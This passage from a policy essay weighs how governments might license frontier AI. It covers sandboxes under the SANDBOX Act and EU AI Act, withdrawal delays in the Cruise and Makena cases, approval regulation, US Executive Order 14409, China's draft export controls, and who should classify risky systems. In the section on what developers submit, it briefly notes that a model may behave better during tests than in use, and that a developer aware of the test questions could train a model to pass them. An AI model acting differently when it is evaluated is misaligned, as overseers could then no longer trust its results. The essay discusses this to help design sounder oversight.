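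Monitoring that relies on participants can also delay a regulator's response, as it did in California's programme for testing driverless cars. The Cato Institute's *AI sandbox* presents that programme as a model, arguing that monitored experiments made a life-saving technology possible. On 2 October 2023 a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. State officials said that Cruise first showed them a video that ended before the dragging, though Cruise disputed this account. The company later admitted filing a false report with federal investigators. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October with immediate effect. The state's power to stop the tests worked as intended, but regulators took three weeks to use it, partly because they depended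 on Cruise for the facts. They would have done better with direct access to the cars' recordings.

The SANDBOX Act contains no comparable power. OSTP could revoke a waiver only if the company had broken its written agreement, and only after giving it 30 days to fix the breach. A company that kept to its agreement while hurting people in a way nobody had foreseen would keep its waiver, although injured consumers could ask a court for an injunction. Suppose a fault harms 100 people a day, and the company reports it after three days and then takes the full 30 days to fix it. By the earlier formula, the fault harms 3,300 people, compared with 400 if the company had taken four days in total, as OpenAI did.

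Another clause could delay even a voluntary withdrawal. A company that wanted to end its trial early would have to report, at least 30 days beforehand, how it had protected consumers from the effects of the withdrawal. This is sensible for a companion chatbot, but the clause makes no exception for emergencies, so a company that immediately pulled a dangerous product would breach it.

European law is better on this point. An authority can suspend a sandbox trial, temporarily or permanently, if nobody can effectively reduce a significant risk. In tests under Article 60, the provider must also have a procedure for promptly recalling the system, and participants can withdraw at any time without giving a reason. The British proposal would also halt a test if unacceptable risks emerged, according to Bird & Bird's *The UK government has announced plans to introduce regulatory sandboxes*.

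### Who pays

Both the AI Act and the SANDBOX Act keep private liability while reducing public penalties. Participants in an EU sandbox remain liable for damage to third parties, but authorities will not fine them under the AI Act if they follow the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith. Under the SANDBOX Act, Cruz's bill, consumers could still sue for actual damages, but agencies could not punish a company for breaking a waived rule as long as it kept to its agreement.

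This is a reasonable bargain, since fines would deter firms from sharing bad news and would not compensate anyone. But people who sue can collect only what the defendant can pay. Cruz's bill does not require insurance or a bond, and many firms that would want waivers are start-ups. The waiver may also make a claim harder to prove, because injured people often use the breach of a safety regulation as evidence of carelessness. An authority that wants the harm to stay recoverable should require participants to hold enough insurance or a large enough bond to cover the maximum loss under the cap, and to pay for proven injuries without a finding of fault.

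### The exit report, and the fight over what follows it

At the end of an EU sandbox trial, the authority writes an exit report on the participant's activities and the lessons learned. The provider can use the report to show that its system complies with the law, and other authorities must take it into account favourably, which can speed up market entry. National authorities also report lessons to the AI Office and recommend changes to the Act.

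The SANDBOX Act would give the results more force. Each year OSTP would send Congress a list of regulations to amend or repeal because companies had operated safely without them. Congress could then pass these changes by simple majorities in both houses, and a Senate minority could not block them with a filibuster.

Cruz argues that outdated rules hold back American developers in competition with China, and that the bill's waivers would let them test products while agencies still manage risks to health and consumers (Senate Commerce Committee, *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership*). Regular reports would then show Congress which rules it needs. *Putting Our AI Regulations to the Test* (Loesel, 2025) compares the scheme to clinical trials for regulations.

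The Center for American Progress' *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse* (September 2026) takes the opposing view that the bill is an unprecedented mechanism for broad federal deregulation rather than an AI bill. The text supports this view, because it covers almost every federal regulation and any product that uses AI in any part, which will soon mean most products. Kraus notes, however, that the bill does not affect federal statutes or state laws, and that the Trump administration was already rescinding some of the rules that companies would want waived. The National Taxpayers Union Foundation's *Rethinking the SANDBOX Act* (2025) also criticizes the bill, but argues that the country needs better-designed sandboxes.

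Loesel's comparison with clinical trials also suggests a flaw in the bill's last step. A clinical trial compares patients who take a drug with similar patients who don't. In Cruz's programme, companies would volunteer, agencies would turn some away, and the rest would sign agreements to control particular risks. If they did no harm, Congress would know that selected companies can operate safely under supervision without a rule, but not whether every company could do so without an agreement, as repeal would allow. Keeping similar companies under the rule for comparison, and making the agreements' safeguards a condition of any repeal, would answer much of this objection.

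### What evaluations of sandboxes have measured

AI sandboxes are too new for anyone to judge their results, so the best evidence comes from finance. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) opened the first well-known regulatory sandbox in 2016. In its own review the following year, the FCA reported that it had accepted 50 of 146 applications to the first two cohorts and that 41 firms went on to test. About 90 per cent of the firms in the first cohort continued towards a wider launch. The FCA also required every firm to have an exit plan for closing its test at any point with as little harm to customers as possible.

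The most careful study of the FCA's scheme is *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024). Firms entered in successive cohorts, so the researchers could compare changes in funding between firms that had entered and firms that had not. Entry increased the capital a firm raised by about 15 per cent and its probability of raising any by about 50 per cent. Firms that entered were also more likely to survive and to obtain patents. The researchers attribute this to investors knowing more about the firms and to lower regulatory costs.

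The comparison removes lasting differences between firms, but not all selection bias. The FCA chose firms that had a genuinely new product and were ready to test it, and such firms may have been about to attract investors anyway. Some of the effect may also come from the FCA's endorsement. Investors who treat admission as a sign of quality will fund the firms that get in instead of similar firms that don't, so total investment may not grow.

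A larger gap is that funding, survival and patents measure benefits to firms, not whether customers suffered less harm than they would have under the ordinary rules or whether firms repaired any harm that occurred. By those measures, a firm that sold a harmful product profitably would count as a success. To find out whether sandboxes keep harm recoverable, researchers would need to record injuries, how long they took to detect and the share that firms remedied, then do the same for similar products outside the sandbox. The SANDBOX Act's reporting rules would collect some of this information, because participants would have to describe each adverse incident and what they did to repair the harm.

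### When correction was slow: the case of Makena

All these schemes assume that the authority will act when a trial goes badly. The United States has tested that assumption since 1992 through accelerated approval of medicines. For serious illnesses, the FDA can approve a drug based on a surrogate endpoint, an early sign, such as a shrinking tumour, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial, and the FDA can withdraw the approval if the trial does not confirm the benefit. Accelerated approval requires permission beforehand, so it is stricter than the experimental track, but both rely on correction afterwards.

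The FDA approved Makena, a hormone injection meant to prevent premature birth, in February 2011. The main evidence was a trial of 463 women who had previously given birth early. About 37 per cent of those who received the drug gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55 per cent of those who received a placebo. The FDA accepted this as a sign that babies would be healthier, and required a larger trial to confirm that they were.

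That trial took until 2018. Once doctors could prescribe Makena, few American women wanted to risk being given a placebo, so the company recruited most of its 1,708 participants in Russia and Ukraine. The results, announced in March 2019, showed no benefit. Eleven per cent of women who received the drug gave birth before 35 weeks, compared with 11.5 per cent of those who received the placebo, and babies in the drug group were no healthier.

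Makena nevertheless stayed on the market for another four years. In October 2019 the FDA's outside advisers voted only 9 to 7 for withdrawal. The FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawal a year later, but the company used its right to a hearing and argued that the drug might still help Americans at higher risk than the women in the trial. At the hearing in October 2022, advisers voted 14 to 1 against keeping the drug on the market. The FDA withdrew its approval in April 2023, 49 months after the results and 12 years after the drug went on sale. All that time, women received injections that carried some risks, including blood clots, and had no proven benefit.

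Makena was an extreme case, but late trials are common. In 2022 the inspector general of the US health department reviewed the 278 accelerated approvals granted through 2021. The FDA had converted 139 to ordinary approval, and 35 had ended in withdrawal. The other 104 still had incomplete trials, and 35 of those had at least one trial past its planned completion date. Accelerated approval also greatly benefited patients with cancer or HIV, who received many effective drugs years before full trials would have ended. Still, one in five approvals with a final result ended in withdrawal, so an authority that uses this method must expect to withdraw approvals regularly.

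### What makes withdrawal work

Makena should have been easy to withdraw. One company sold it, doctors controlled who received it, and each patient needed it for only a few months. The withdrawal procedure caused the delay, and a sandbox can avoid much of that delay by settling some matters before the trial begins.

The study that will decide the outcome should start before access widens, while people still have a reason to join it. At the end of 2022, Congress gave the FDA the power to require this, along with a faster procedure for withdrawing approval. For an AI system, the authority could admit users in random order, so that those still waiting serve as a comparison group.

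The authority and the participant should also agree in writing which result would end the trial. Makena's manufacturer could argue for years about whether results from Russian and Ukrainian women were a fair test of the drug because nobody had settled the point before the company began recruiting them. It is harder to agree in advance about harms that nobody foresees, so the authority also needs a general power to suspend the trial.

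Suspension should take effect immediately and last through any appeal. This gives the participant an incentive to seek a quick decision, whereas Makena's manufacturer kept earning money throughout the dispute. Wrongful suspensions will harm innocent firms, but a short deadline for deciding appeals would limit the harm.

Permission should expire on a fixed date unless the participant produces evidence for renewing it. If Makena's approval had lapsed in 2019 without proof of benefit, the company would have had to persuade the FDA to restore it. The SANDBOX Act would put the burden on OSTP instead, requiring it to renew a waiver unless it found a reason not to.

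Without such terms, the company may be able to keep operating while it contests the order. If so, an examiner estimating how long it will take to stop a harm should include the time the authority needs to win the dispute, not only the time it takes to switch off a server.

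## Running the approval track

Makena's manufacturer gained from every month of delay in withdrawing the drug. On the approval track, a slow decision harms the developer and anyone who would have benefited from the product.

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, define approval regulation as a system in which a regulator makes a firm test its product before taking a further step, then uses the results to decide whether the firm may take it. Many rules include only the testing or only the power to refuse. For example, a law may make developers publish test results but let them release whatever they like, or it may let officials grant or refuse a licence on other grounds without requiring tests.

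Testing and the power to refuse approval work better together. A regulator that can refuse permission can also insist on how firms run their tests, because firms need results it will accept. Firms also test more when they expect the regulator to be harder to convince than their own managers. Most of the cost of approval regulation comes from this testing rather than from the decision itself. The prospect of refusal also influences firms beyond a single product. Drug companies earn more from new medicines than from old ones, so they want a good reputation with the officials who will judge the next one. Large AI developers are in a similar position, but a group that plans to publish one model and disband doesn't have this incentive.

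According to Carpenter and Ezell, prior approval works for medicines because the regulator can identify the product and the firm, knows how to measure the risk, and can observe both testing and unauthorized development. It also helps that the number of firms is manageable and that doctors and insurers do some of the policing. Frontier AI meets these conditions unevenly, though they stress that this could change. The problems arise at different points in an application.

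### What triggers review

An AI model changes whenever someone trains it further or connects it to new tools, whereas a medicine is the same molecule in every pill. Carpenter and Ezell point out that either change can alter the model's risk, so it is unclear when a modified model counts as a new product. One team would need about 82 years to review 1,000 modified versions at 30 days each. But if modified versions needed no review, a developer could get approval for a weak model and strengthen it afterwards.

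For a hosted model, the authority's approval could cover every later version that stays below a stated score on tests of dangerous abilities. The developer would have to apply again before offering a version that exceeded that score. This doesn't work for published weights, because other people will make the later versions. The authority should instead treat the application as covering everything a competent team could turn the weights into.

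When approval is required also matters, because someone can steal a model that its developer has decided not to release, whereas a medicine that fails its trials sits on a shelf and endangers nobody. Carpenter and Ezell therefore raise the possibility of requiring approval before a large training run, or before anyone operates a data centre that holds such models. At that stage there is no finished model to test, so the authority could judge little except security and the developer's plans, and would still need a second review before publication.

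### What the developer submits, and what it has to prove

The FDA deals with a "sponsor", the firm that prepares the application, which may not be the firm that discovered the drug. AI needs a similar rule because the company that trained a model is often not the one that offers it to the public. The company offering it may add its own safeguards but lack the expertise or information to test the underlying model. For a weight release, the sponsor should be whoever intends to publish the weights, and they should need access to the original developer's records in order to apply.

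An application should include the model itself, the results of every relevant test and a description of how the developer secures the weights. The authority needs every result because an AI developer can test a model privately as often as it likes and report only the passes. Drug regulators, by contrast, usually know about trials because firms need permission to start them. If a dangerous model has a 30 per cent chance of passing an unreliable test, a developer that runs the test five times has an 83 per cent chance of getting at least one pass. The authority can prevent selective reporting by making developers register tests before they run them, or by running the decisive tests itself.

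Deciding what the results show is harder. Drug regulators know most of the ways a drug can hurt people, such as damaging the liver, and trials with many patients let them estimate how often those harms will occur. Nobody can reliably estimate the probability of many harms from frontier AI, and there may be some that nobody has imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, to regulators' stress tests of banks. Stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. A model may also behave better during tests than in use.

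An authority can avoid part of this problem by asking what people could do with a model instead of what they are likely to do. For example, examiners can measure whether a skilled team with $50,000 and a month to work can get the altered model to break into a copy of a hospital's network, whereas nobody can measure the chance that a stranger will use a model to attack a real hospital.

The developer should have to prove that the model stays below such limits. It can't prove that a model will never do harm, so an authority that demanded that proof would refuse every application. If officials fear a danger outside the published tests, they should have to describe how it would happen and give the developer a chance to respond. Carpenter and Ezell warn that being able to imagine a horrific result does not by itself justify the most restrictive response.

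Checking all this requires staff. Carpenter and Ezell note that US government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and that regulators see hundreds of indicators on each bank every quarter. Frontier AI developers receive much less scrutiny, and what they document varies by company.

### From deadline to appeal

Silence should never count as permission on the approval track, though tacit approval can be acceptable on the experimental track. Because this rule would let an authority block a product indefinitely by doing nothing, a developer whose application is overdue should be able to ask a court to order a decision within days. The review deadline should also be shorter than the delay that refusal would achieve. If a rival is likely to publish an equivalent model in five months, a six-month review will end after the decision has lost most of its value.

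The authority needs options besides approval and refusal. It could refuse publication but allow the developer to host the model, or postpone the decision until a specific defence is ready. The worked example suggests that hosting the model first will often be the best option.

Conditions are useful only if someone can enforce them after approval. The FDA can require further studies of a medicine, change its label or withdraw it, and Carpenter and Ezell observe that this makes the original approval reversible in practice. But follow-up studies often run late, and not only after accelerated approvals. In a study they cite of medicines approved in 2008, firms had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do further studies five years later. The authority can let the developer of a hosted model meet some conditions after approval, because it can suspend the service if the developer breaks them.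 A developer releasing weights should have to meet every important condition before publication.

A developer who is refused permission to publish can appeal and publish later if it wins, but someone who thinks the authority was wrong to grant permission has no effective remedy once the weights are public. The authority should therefore publish its reasons for granting permission perhaps two weeks before the permission takes effect, so that opponents have time to ask a court to intervene.

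### The American framework

In early June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created a voluntary government review of frontier models. The law firm WilmerHale's summary, *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models*, explains that national security agencies will use classified tests of hacking ability to determine which models the order covers. A developer may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before release. The government can share that access with "trusted partners" so they can strengthen important systems. The order does not require a licence or safety testing, and the developer still decides when to release the model.

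The White House drew up a more detailed framework and showed it to selected companies on 4 August, but did not publish it. According to Axios' *Scoop*, which relied on people briefed at those meetings, a covered model is one that is closed, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. The framework does not clearly define the last two terms. It also states that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after their release.

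During the review, the developer must limit its own employees' access to the model, keep the model in a highly secure environment and record who uses it. These conditions reduce the risk of theft at a time when few defenders have seen the model. Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. Examiners then test almost the same model that the public will get, but the review comes when a delay hurts the developer most.

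The exemption for open models may not last. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported that officials had told the industry they were considering an extension to open-weight models. 新华网's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a article from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua based on American reports, added that open-weight models might face review later if their capabilities jumped. No extension appears to have become public since. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* confirms that the White House kept the framework private after finalizing it in August. In mid-October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covers.

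This is not approval regulation under Carpenter and Ezell's definition, because testing is voluntary and the government has no veto. Conner nevertheless calls it a de facto licensing system, and some people in the industry told reporters that releasing a model without review would be risky. Developers have reason to think so, because days after Trump signed the order, the government used export controls to make Anthropic suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A company that declines a voluntary review knows the government may later act against its model under a different law.

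Informal pressure of this kind may produce much of the caution that a veto would, but it doesn't give the developer the protections of a proper procedure, such as a published standard to meet and a way to appeal a refusal.

### China's draft export controls

On 16 October, China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's list of prohibited and restricted exports. Announcement No. 48 (商务部, 2026) includes 23 technologies related to AI, and the others concern medicine and solar power. Companies may not export a prohibited technology, but may apply for a licence to export a restricted one.

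The ministry's spokesperson gave examples in 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), an interview published by the state broadcaster. The draft would prohibit exports of AI technology that generates and mutates malicious code, and restrict exports of technology that helps people find software vulnerabilities. It would also restrict exports of models with more than 2 trillion parameters, according to the Chinese news organization Caixin in 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026).

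Factors other than size can also trigger controls. 玉渊谭天's *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), a commentary from an account linked to the state broadcaster, explains that the draft would prohibit exports of models of any size trained on what Chinese law calls core data, and restrict exports of those trained on "important" data. The draft would also restrict AI agents above a certain performance level, and prohibit their export if they were built mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work.

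A size threshold is easy to apply but a poor measure of danger. GLM-5.3 can build complete attacks by itself, yet it has 753 billion parameters, well under half the threshold. The separate entries on malicious code and vulnerability discovery might cover a similar future model, but officials would have to test it to find out.

How a company supplies a restricted model matters as much as what the model can do. The spokesperson said the test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. Installing a model on a foreign customer's computers counts as an export, but letting foreigners use it through a website, an app or a programming interface does not, because the weights stay where they are. A Chinese company can obtain an automatic licence to install the model on its own cloud servers abroad, where the ministry considers the risk relatively controllable.

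So far this resembles the distinction between hosted models and published weights, but the draft also offers an automatic licence for releasing AI technology as open source. The spokesperson said this licence essentially allows export as soon as the company files its report. Technology that is already public falls outside the rules. The automatic licence presumably does not cover prohibited technologies, since companies may not export those at all.

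A company might therefore need full permission to give a restricted model's weights to one foreign bank, but have to file little more than a form to publish them for everyone. The bank would at least be an identifiable recipient that had signed a contract. Under the reversibility rule, publishing the weights should be much harder to approve.

Until the revised list takes effect, exporters have to register before they transfer or license any of the technologies abroad, and they judge for themselves whether this duty applies. On the form, they mainly state who the parties are, where the technology is going, what it is for and how much it is worth. The announcement does not mention test results. Registration has not obviously slowed anyone down. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) repeats the state-linked account's report, published a week after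 the announcement, that both companies had registered and then released models openly and licensed them abroad.

The public could comment on the draft until 15 November. The ministries do not appear to have announced a final list since then, so the thresholds and the treatment of open-source release may still change.

### Why the two schemes sort in opposite directions

The American framework covers closed models, which developers usually host, but not open ones. China's draft covers transfers of the technology itself but not hosted access. Both treat open publication leniently, although the Chinese government will at least know about such releases in advance.

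Neither government based its scheme mainly on whether harm could be undone. The American order is about cybersecurity and is mainly meant to let defenders see dangerous models early. This purpose explains the emphasis on closed models better than reversibility does. The most capable models have usually been closed, so reviewing them gives the earliest warning of what attackers will soon be able to do. The exemption matters little while American open-weight models trail the frontier, as Amazon's Ergo does by nearly six months on a general index. It would matter much more if an American developer wanted to publish weights with a hacking ability that no public model yet had.

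China's spokesperson said that the controls would prevent technology from getting out of control or spreading improperly, which comes close to a concern about irreversibility. But the spokesperson also emphasized protecting sensitive systems, supporting open-source development and following other major economies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) describes the draft as a way to limit transfers of technology that China considers vital to its competition with Washington. The ministries also intend to remove technologies from the list when they are no longer advanced. This makes sense if the aim is to protect a lead, and it can also make sense on grounds of marginal risk, although outdated technology can still be harmful.

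### Laws that require disclosure instead of permission

The European Union also treats open release as a reason for lighter rules, at least at first. Under the AI Act, providers of general-purpose models must prepare technical documentation for the authorities and information for companies that build on the model. Providers that publish a model's weights, architecture and instructions for use under a free and open-source licence are exempt from those duties, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

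The exemption ends when a model poses systemic risk, which the Act presumes if training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The provider must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents, whether or not the model's weights are public. The provider doesn't need permission to release the model, but the Commission can later order the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it.

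California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) applies to developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. The largest must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and every developer must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law's definition of deployment covers both hosting a model and letting others copy it, so it doesn't distinguish reversible releases from irreversible ones.

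New York's RAISE Act shortens the normal reporting deadline to 72 hours. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated amendments that brought the law much closer to California's. Even under the original prohibition, the developer would have been the first to judge whether the risk was unreasonable. Illinois now has a frontier law too, and like the laws in California and New York, it requires disclosure rather than permission.

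| | US framework | China's draft | EU AI Act | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hosted model** | Voluntary review if it is closed, state of the art and a national security risk | Outside the rules | Extra duties if it poses systemic risk | Disclosure if training exceeded the threshold |
| **Published weights** | Outside the framework | Automatic licence | Fewer duties, unless the model poses systemic risk | Same as for a hosted model |
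| **Testing** | By the government, with the developer's consent | None mentioned in the announcement | By the provider, for systemic risk | By the developer, which publishes a summary |
| **Can the authority refuse beforehand?** | No | Yes, for a restricted technology without an automatic licence | No | No |

Disclosure laws could supply much of what an approval track needs. A developer that has published a plan for catastrophic risks has already described the tests it runs and the results that would worry it, and an authority could judge its application against that plan. But disclosure alone relies on customers, journalists, investors or courts to respond to what they read, and their response may be enough to get a hosted model corrected but not to undo the release of a model's weights.

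### The objection that approval is censorship

American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, which is stopping people from publishing something instead of punishing them afterwards. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to let the government block newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. A developer could argue that a file of model weights is also a publication, and that an authority has no more right to require approval for it than for a newspaper.

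Courts have not settled whether model weights are speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a dispute over encryption exports, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The argument is weaker for weights because people cannot read billions of numbers to learn a developer's ideas. But researchers do learn from studying weights, and publishing them is a normal way to share scientific work.

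Even if weights are speech, the government may be able to regulate what they do. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld an order against posting it online, because the order targeted the program's function. An approval rule based on whether a model can carry out an attack would have a better chance in court than one based on the opinions it expresses. A review of a model for political bias would be very hard to defend.

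The Supreme Court has also set procedural requirements for permit systems for speech. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), it required film censors to act quickly, go to court to stop a film and bear the burden of proof there. Those requirements are hard to reconcile with approval regulation, which makes the applicant produce the evidence. But in *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Court held that content-neutral permit systems need not meet all of them, as long as officials follow adequate standards and courts can review their decisions. A challenge to a rule about dangerous capabilities could therefore depend on whether the court considers the rule content-neutral.

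An authority that wants its rule to survive should publish its criteria, set short deadlines and provide for rapid court review, which are good practice anyway. The American framework would fare badly if it became compulsory in its present form, because developers have not seen its standards and so could not follow them.

### The objection that someone else will publish

In 1979 a judge temporarily stopped *The Progressive*, an American magazine, from publishing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information. The order had delayed publication for about six months.

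The same could happen to a refused model, and the earlier lag figures suggest that the delay will often be a matter of months. Carpenter and Ezell list foreign activity as one of the things that can undermine a domestic approval system. They note that the companies supplying the computing power might still notice unreported training runs, because the runs are so large. That would help an authority enforce its rules at home but would give it no power over a foreign developer.

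As the marginal risk argument implies, this objection is much weaker for the first model with a dangerous ability than for later ones. A refusal would also cause a longer delay if a foreign government cooperated. China's draft shows that its government is willing to keep some offensive AI technologies in the country, but it has not said it would stop a Chinese company from publishing a powerful general model.

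### The objections about delay and large companies

A 30-day wait is short for medicine but not for AI. It is almost half the 64 days by which Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed the closed frontier at its release. Because the American framework exempts open models, a closed developer that waits a month gives its open-weight competitors a month to catch up. If the rule covered every model with the same dangerous abilities, waiting would put companies at less of a disadvantage, although users would still have to wait.

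An authority can also shorten the wait without weakening the tests. It could examine early versions while the developer is still training the model, then spend the last week checking whether the final version differs in any important way. This requires more examiners, and early results may not hold for the finished model. But the review delays release only if it continues after the model is otherwise ready.

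Critics also argue that approval favours established companies. A large developer can pay for tests, lawyers and secure facilities more easily than a start-up or university can. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) objects that only big companies have read the American framework's rules, and that the White House largely left open-source developers out of the preview. If the framework is later extended to open models, those developers will have had less time to prepare and less chance to influence it.

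Officials have defended the secrecy by citing national security and saying that the framework is still evolving. There is a reasonable case for classifying the tests, since a developer that knew the questions could train its model to answer them. But Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, whom Mitchell quotes, sees "no good reason to hide how the program works". A government can publish who must apply, what happens during the review and how long it takes without revealing the test questions.

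Large companies would keep an advantage even if everything were public. Carpenter and Ezell suspect that approval regulation may work best in an industry with few firms, because the regulator can watch them all. If so, an authority has its own reason to tolerate concentration, which should make everyone else more careful about it. The authority can keep most small developers out of the approval track by requiring approval only for dangerous abilities that their models lack. For the few that need approval, it could run the tests at public expense and base fees on revenue. It should not lower the standard for them, because a small developer's published weights are as hard to recall as a large one's.

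## Choosing who classifies

Someone must decide whether an activity belongs on the experimental track or the approval track before either process can begin. This decision gets less attention than an approval but can matter more, because approval examiners never see an activity that the classifying body has wrongly put on the experimental track.

An ideal classifying body would know the system well, gain nothing from either classification, decide quickly, and have to defend its decision to someone who could overturn it, but no existing kind of body does all four.

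| Classifying body | Knowledge | Incentive | Speed | Openness to challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Best on the system, weaker on how strangers will use it | Gains from a lenient answer | Immediate | Low, unless it must publish its reasons |
| Government agency | Depends on staff and access, but may include secret intelligence | Takes more blame for disasters than for delays | Weeks or months | High if the criteria are public and courts can review them |
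| Independent assessor | Good, if the developer gives full access | Depends on who pays | Weeks | Fairly high, since others can repeat the tests |
| Expert panel | Broad, but members work part-time | Depends on who appoints | Slow | Fairly high, if the panel gives written reasons |
| Numerical trigger | Only what the number measures | None, but developers can design around it | Immediate | People can dispute the measurement but not the result |

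### Developers that classify themselves

Under the EU's AI Act, the developer makes the first decision about whether a system is high-risk. The Act lists uses of AI, such as recruitment and credit scoring, that normally count as high-risk. Article 6(3) exempts a listed system if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task. Software that puts CVs into a standard format could qualify unless it also profiles the applicants, because the exemption never covers profiling.

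Under Article 6(4), a provider that considers its system exempt must document why before selling it and show authorities the document on request. The 2024 text also required the provider to register the system in an EU database, but Digital Policy Alert lists changes to a registration requirement among the 2026 amendments, so this duty may have changed. The Commission has also issued draft classification guidelines, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the digital omnibus*. Because the duties on these systems do not start until December 2027, nobody knows yet how often providers will wrongly claim the exemption.

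In the United States, a manufacturer has needed the FDA's approval for a new food additive since 1958, unless qualified experts generally recognize the substance as safe for its intended use. Congress meant the exception for ingredients like oil and vinegar. But the FDA lets manufacturers decide whether a substance qualifies, and they don't have to tell the agency what they decided. In effect, each manufacturer chooses whether its product goes through approval.

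*Conflicts of Interest in Approvals of Additives to Food* (Neltner, Alger and colleagues, 2013) examined 451 of these decisions, which manufacturers had voluntarily reported to the FDA between 1997 and 2012. The manufacturer's own employees made 22.4 per cent of the safety judgements, employees of a consulting firm it had chosen made 13.3 per cent, and expert panels picked by the manufacturer or its consultants made the other 64.3 per cent. No manufacturer used a standing panel chosen by an independent third party. Of the 290 panels, 225 included at least one of the same ten people, and one person sat on 128.

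The study did not test whether these people judged wrongly, and its authors acknowledge that someone with a conflict of interest may still act with integrity. A critic quoted in NutraIngredients-USA's *Conflicts of interest are ‘ubiquitous’ in GRAS determinations, alleges study* replied that the researchers should be pleased to see such an experienced toxicologist on so many panels. Experience is a good reason to hire someone again, but manufacturers are also unlikely to rehire an expert who often rejects their ingredients.

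The pattern continued after the FDA published draft advice in 2017 on avoiding such conflicts. Matouskova, Neltner and Maffini (2023), in *Out of balance*, reviewed 403 notices from 2015 to 2020 and found that seven people held 46 per cent of the panel seats. None of the panels that met in the three years after the draft was published followed its non-binding recommendations.

These studies cover only the decisions that manufacturers chose to report. FDA's *Substances Generally Recognized as Safe*, an economic analysis from 2026, assumes that another 1,000 to 3,000 substances are in use without any notice. Even a manufacturer that reports can ask the FDA to stop evaluating its notice instead of answering the agency's questions, and can then sell the substance anyway, as Matouskova and colleagues explain. Of the 1,215 notices that the FDA had finished with by March 2025, it rejected 23 as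 having an insufficient basis, and manufacturers had asked it to stop evaluating another 231.

Mistakes are also hard to notice afterwards. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Pew Study Details Conflicts of Interest in Food Additives Safety Reviews* (2013) points out that an illness is often hard to link to one additive, especially if it develops slowly. Neltner and colleagues found only one occasion in 15 years when the FDA went looking for a safety judgement that nobody had sent it. After reports of serious injuries and deaths among young people, the FDA asked four makers of caffeinated alcoholic drinks whether they had determined that the caffeine was safe, and none had.

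In August 2026 the FDA proposed making it compulsory for manufacturers to notify the agency of their decisions, at an estimated cost of about $10.5 million a year. Manufacturers would still make the first judgement and could keep selling a substance before and during the FDA's review, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (Reynolds, Brossi and colleagues (2026)). For substances already on the market, they could for a limited time file a shorter form without the safety data.

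Self-classification can be good enough for recoverable harms if developers expect someone to check. Suppose a developer saves €1 million by wrongly keeping its product off the approval track, and the authority audits one in twenty classifications and finds every mistake in those it audits. The penalty must then exceed €20 million to make cheating unprofitable. Many start-ups could not pay that, so the authority would have to audit them more often. Once a model's weights are published, an audit is too late whatever the penalty. Self-classification has also failed in aviation and nuclear power, where some of the harm was permanent.

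### The National Security Agency as classifier

Executive Order 14409, which created the voluntary American review of frontier models, gives the main power to classify models to the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects electronic intelligence and protects sensitive government systems. Under the order's text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the NSA develops classified tests of hacking ability with the Treasury and the government's cybersecurity agency. After consulting other officials, the NSA's director determines the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Read strictly, this lets the director set only the threshold. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and accountability gaps in Trump's new AI executive order* interprets it as also giving the director the final decision on each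 model.

The NSA's knowledge makes it a strong choice, because few other organizations know as much about breaking into computers, and much of what it knows is secret. Its incentives are less clear, because it uses software flaws for spying and so has its own reasons to want early access to a model that finds them. Its expertise is also narrow. It would not cover a model that could help someone design a biological virus but was poor at hacking, however irreversible the harm.

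The arrangement does worst on openness to challenge. A developer can decline to hand over a model for review, but according to Breaking Defense (2026), the developer cannot opt out of the NSA's assessment and may never learn the result. The order also gives no one a right to enforce it in court. It rules out using this section of the order to create compulsory licensing, which limits the formal consequences of a wrong label, but developers may still fear informal ones.

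The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director both sets the standard and judges whether models meet it, so nobody outside can catch an error. If the tests measure the wrong skill, for example, the NSA will consistently misclassify models and have no reason to notice.

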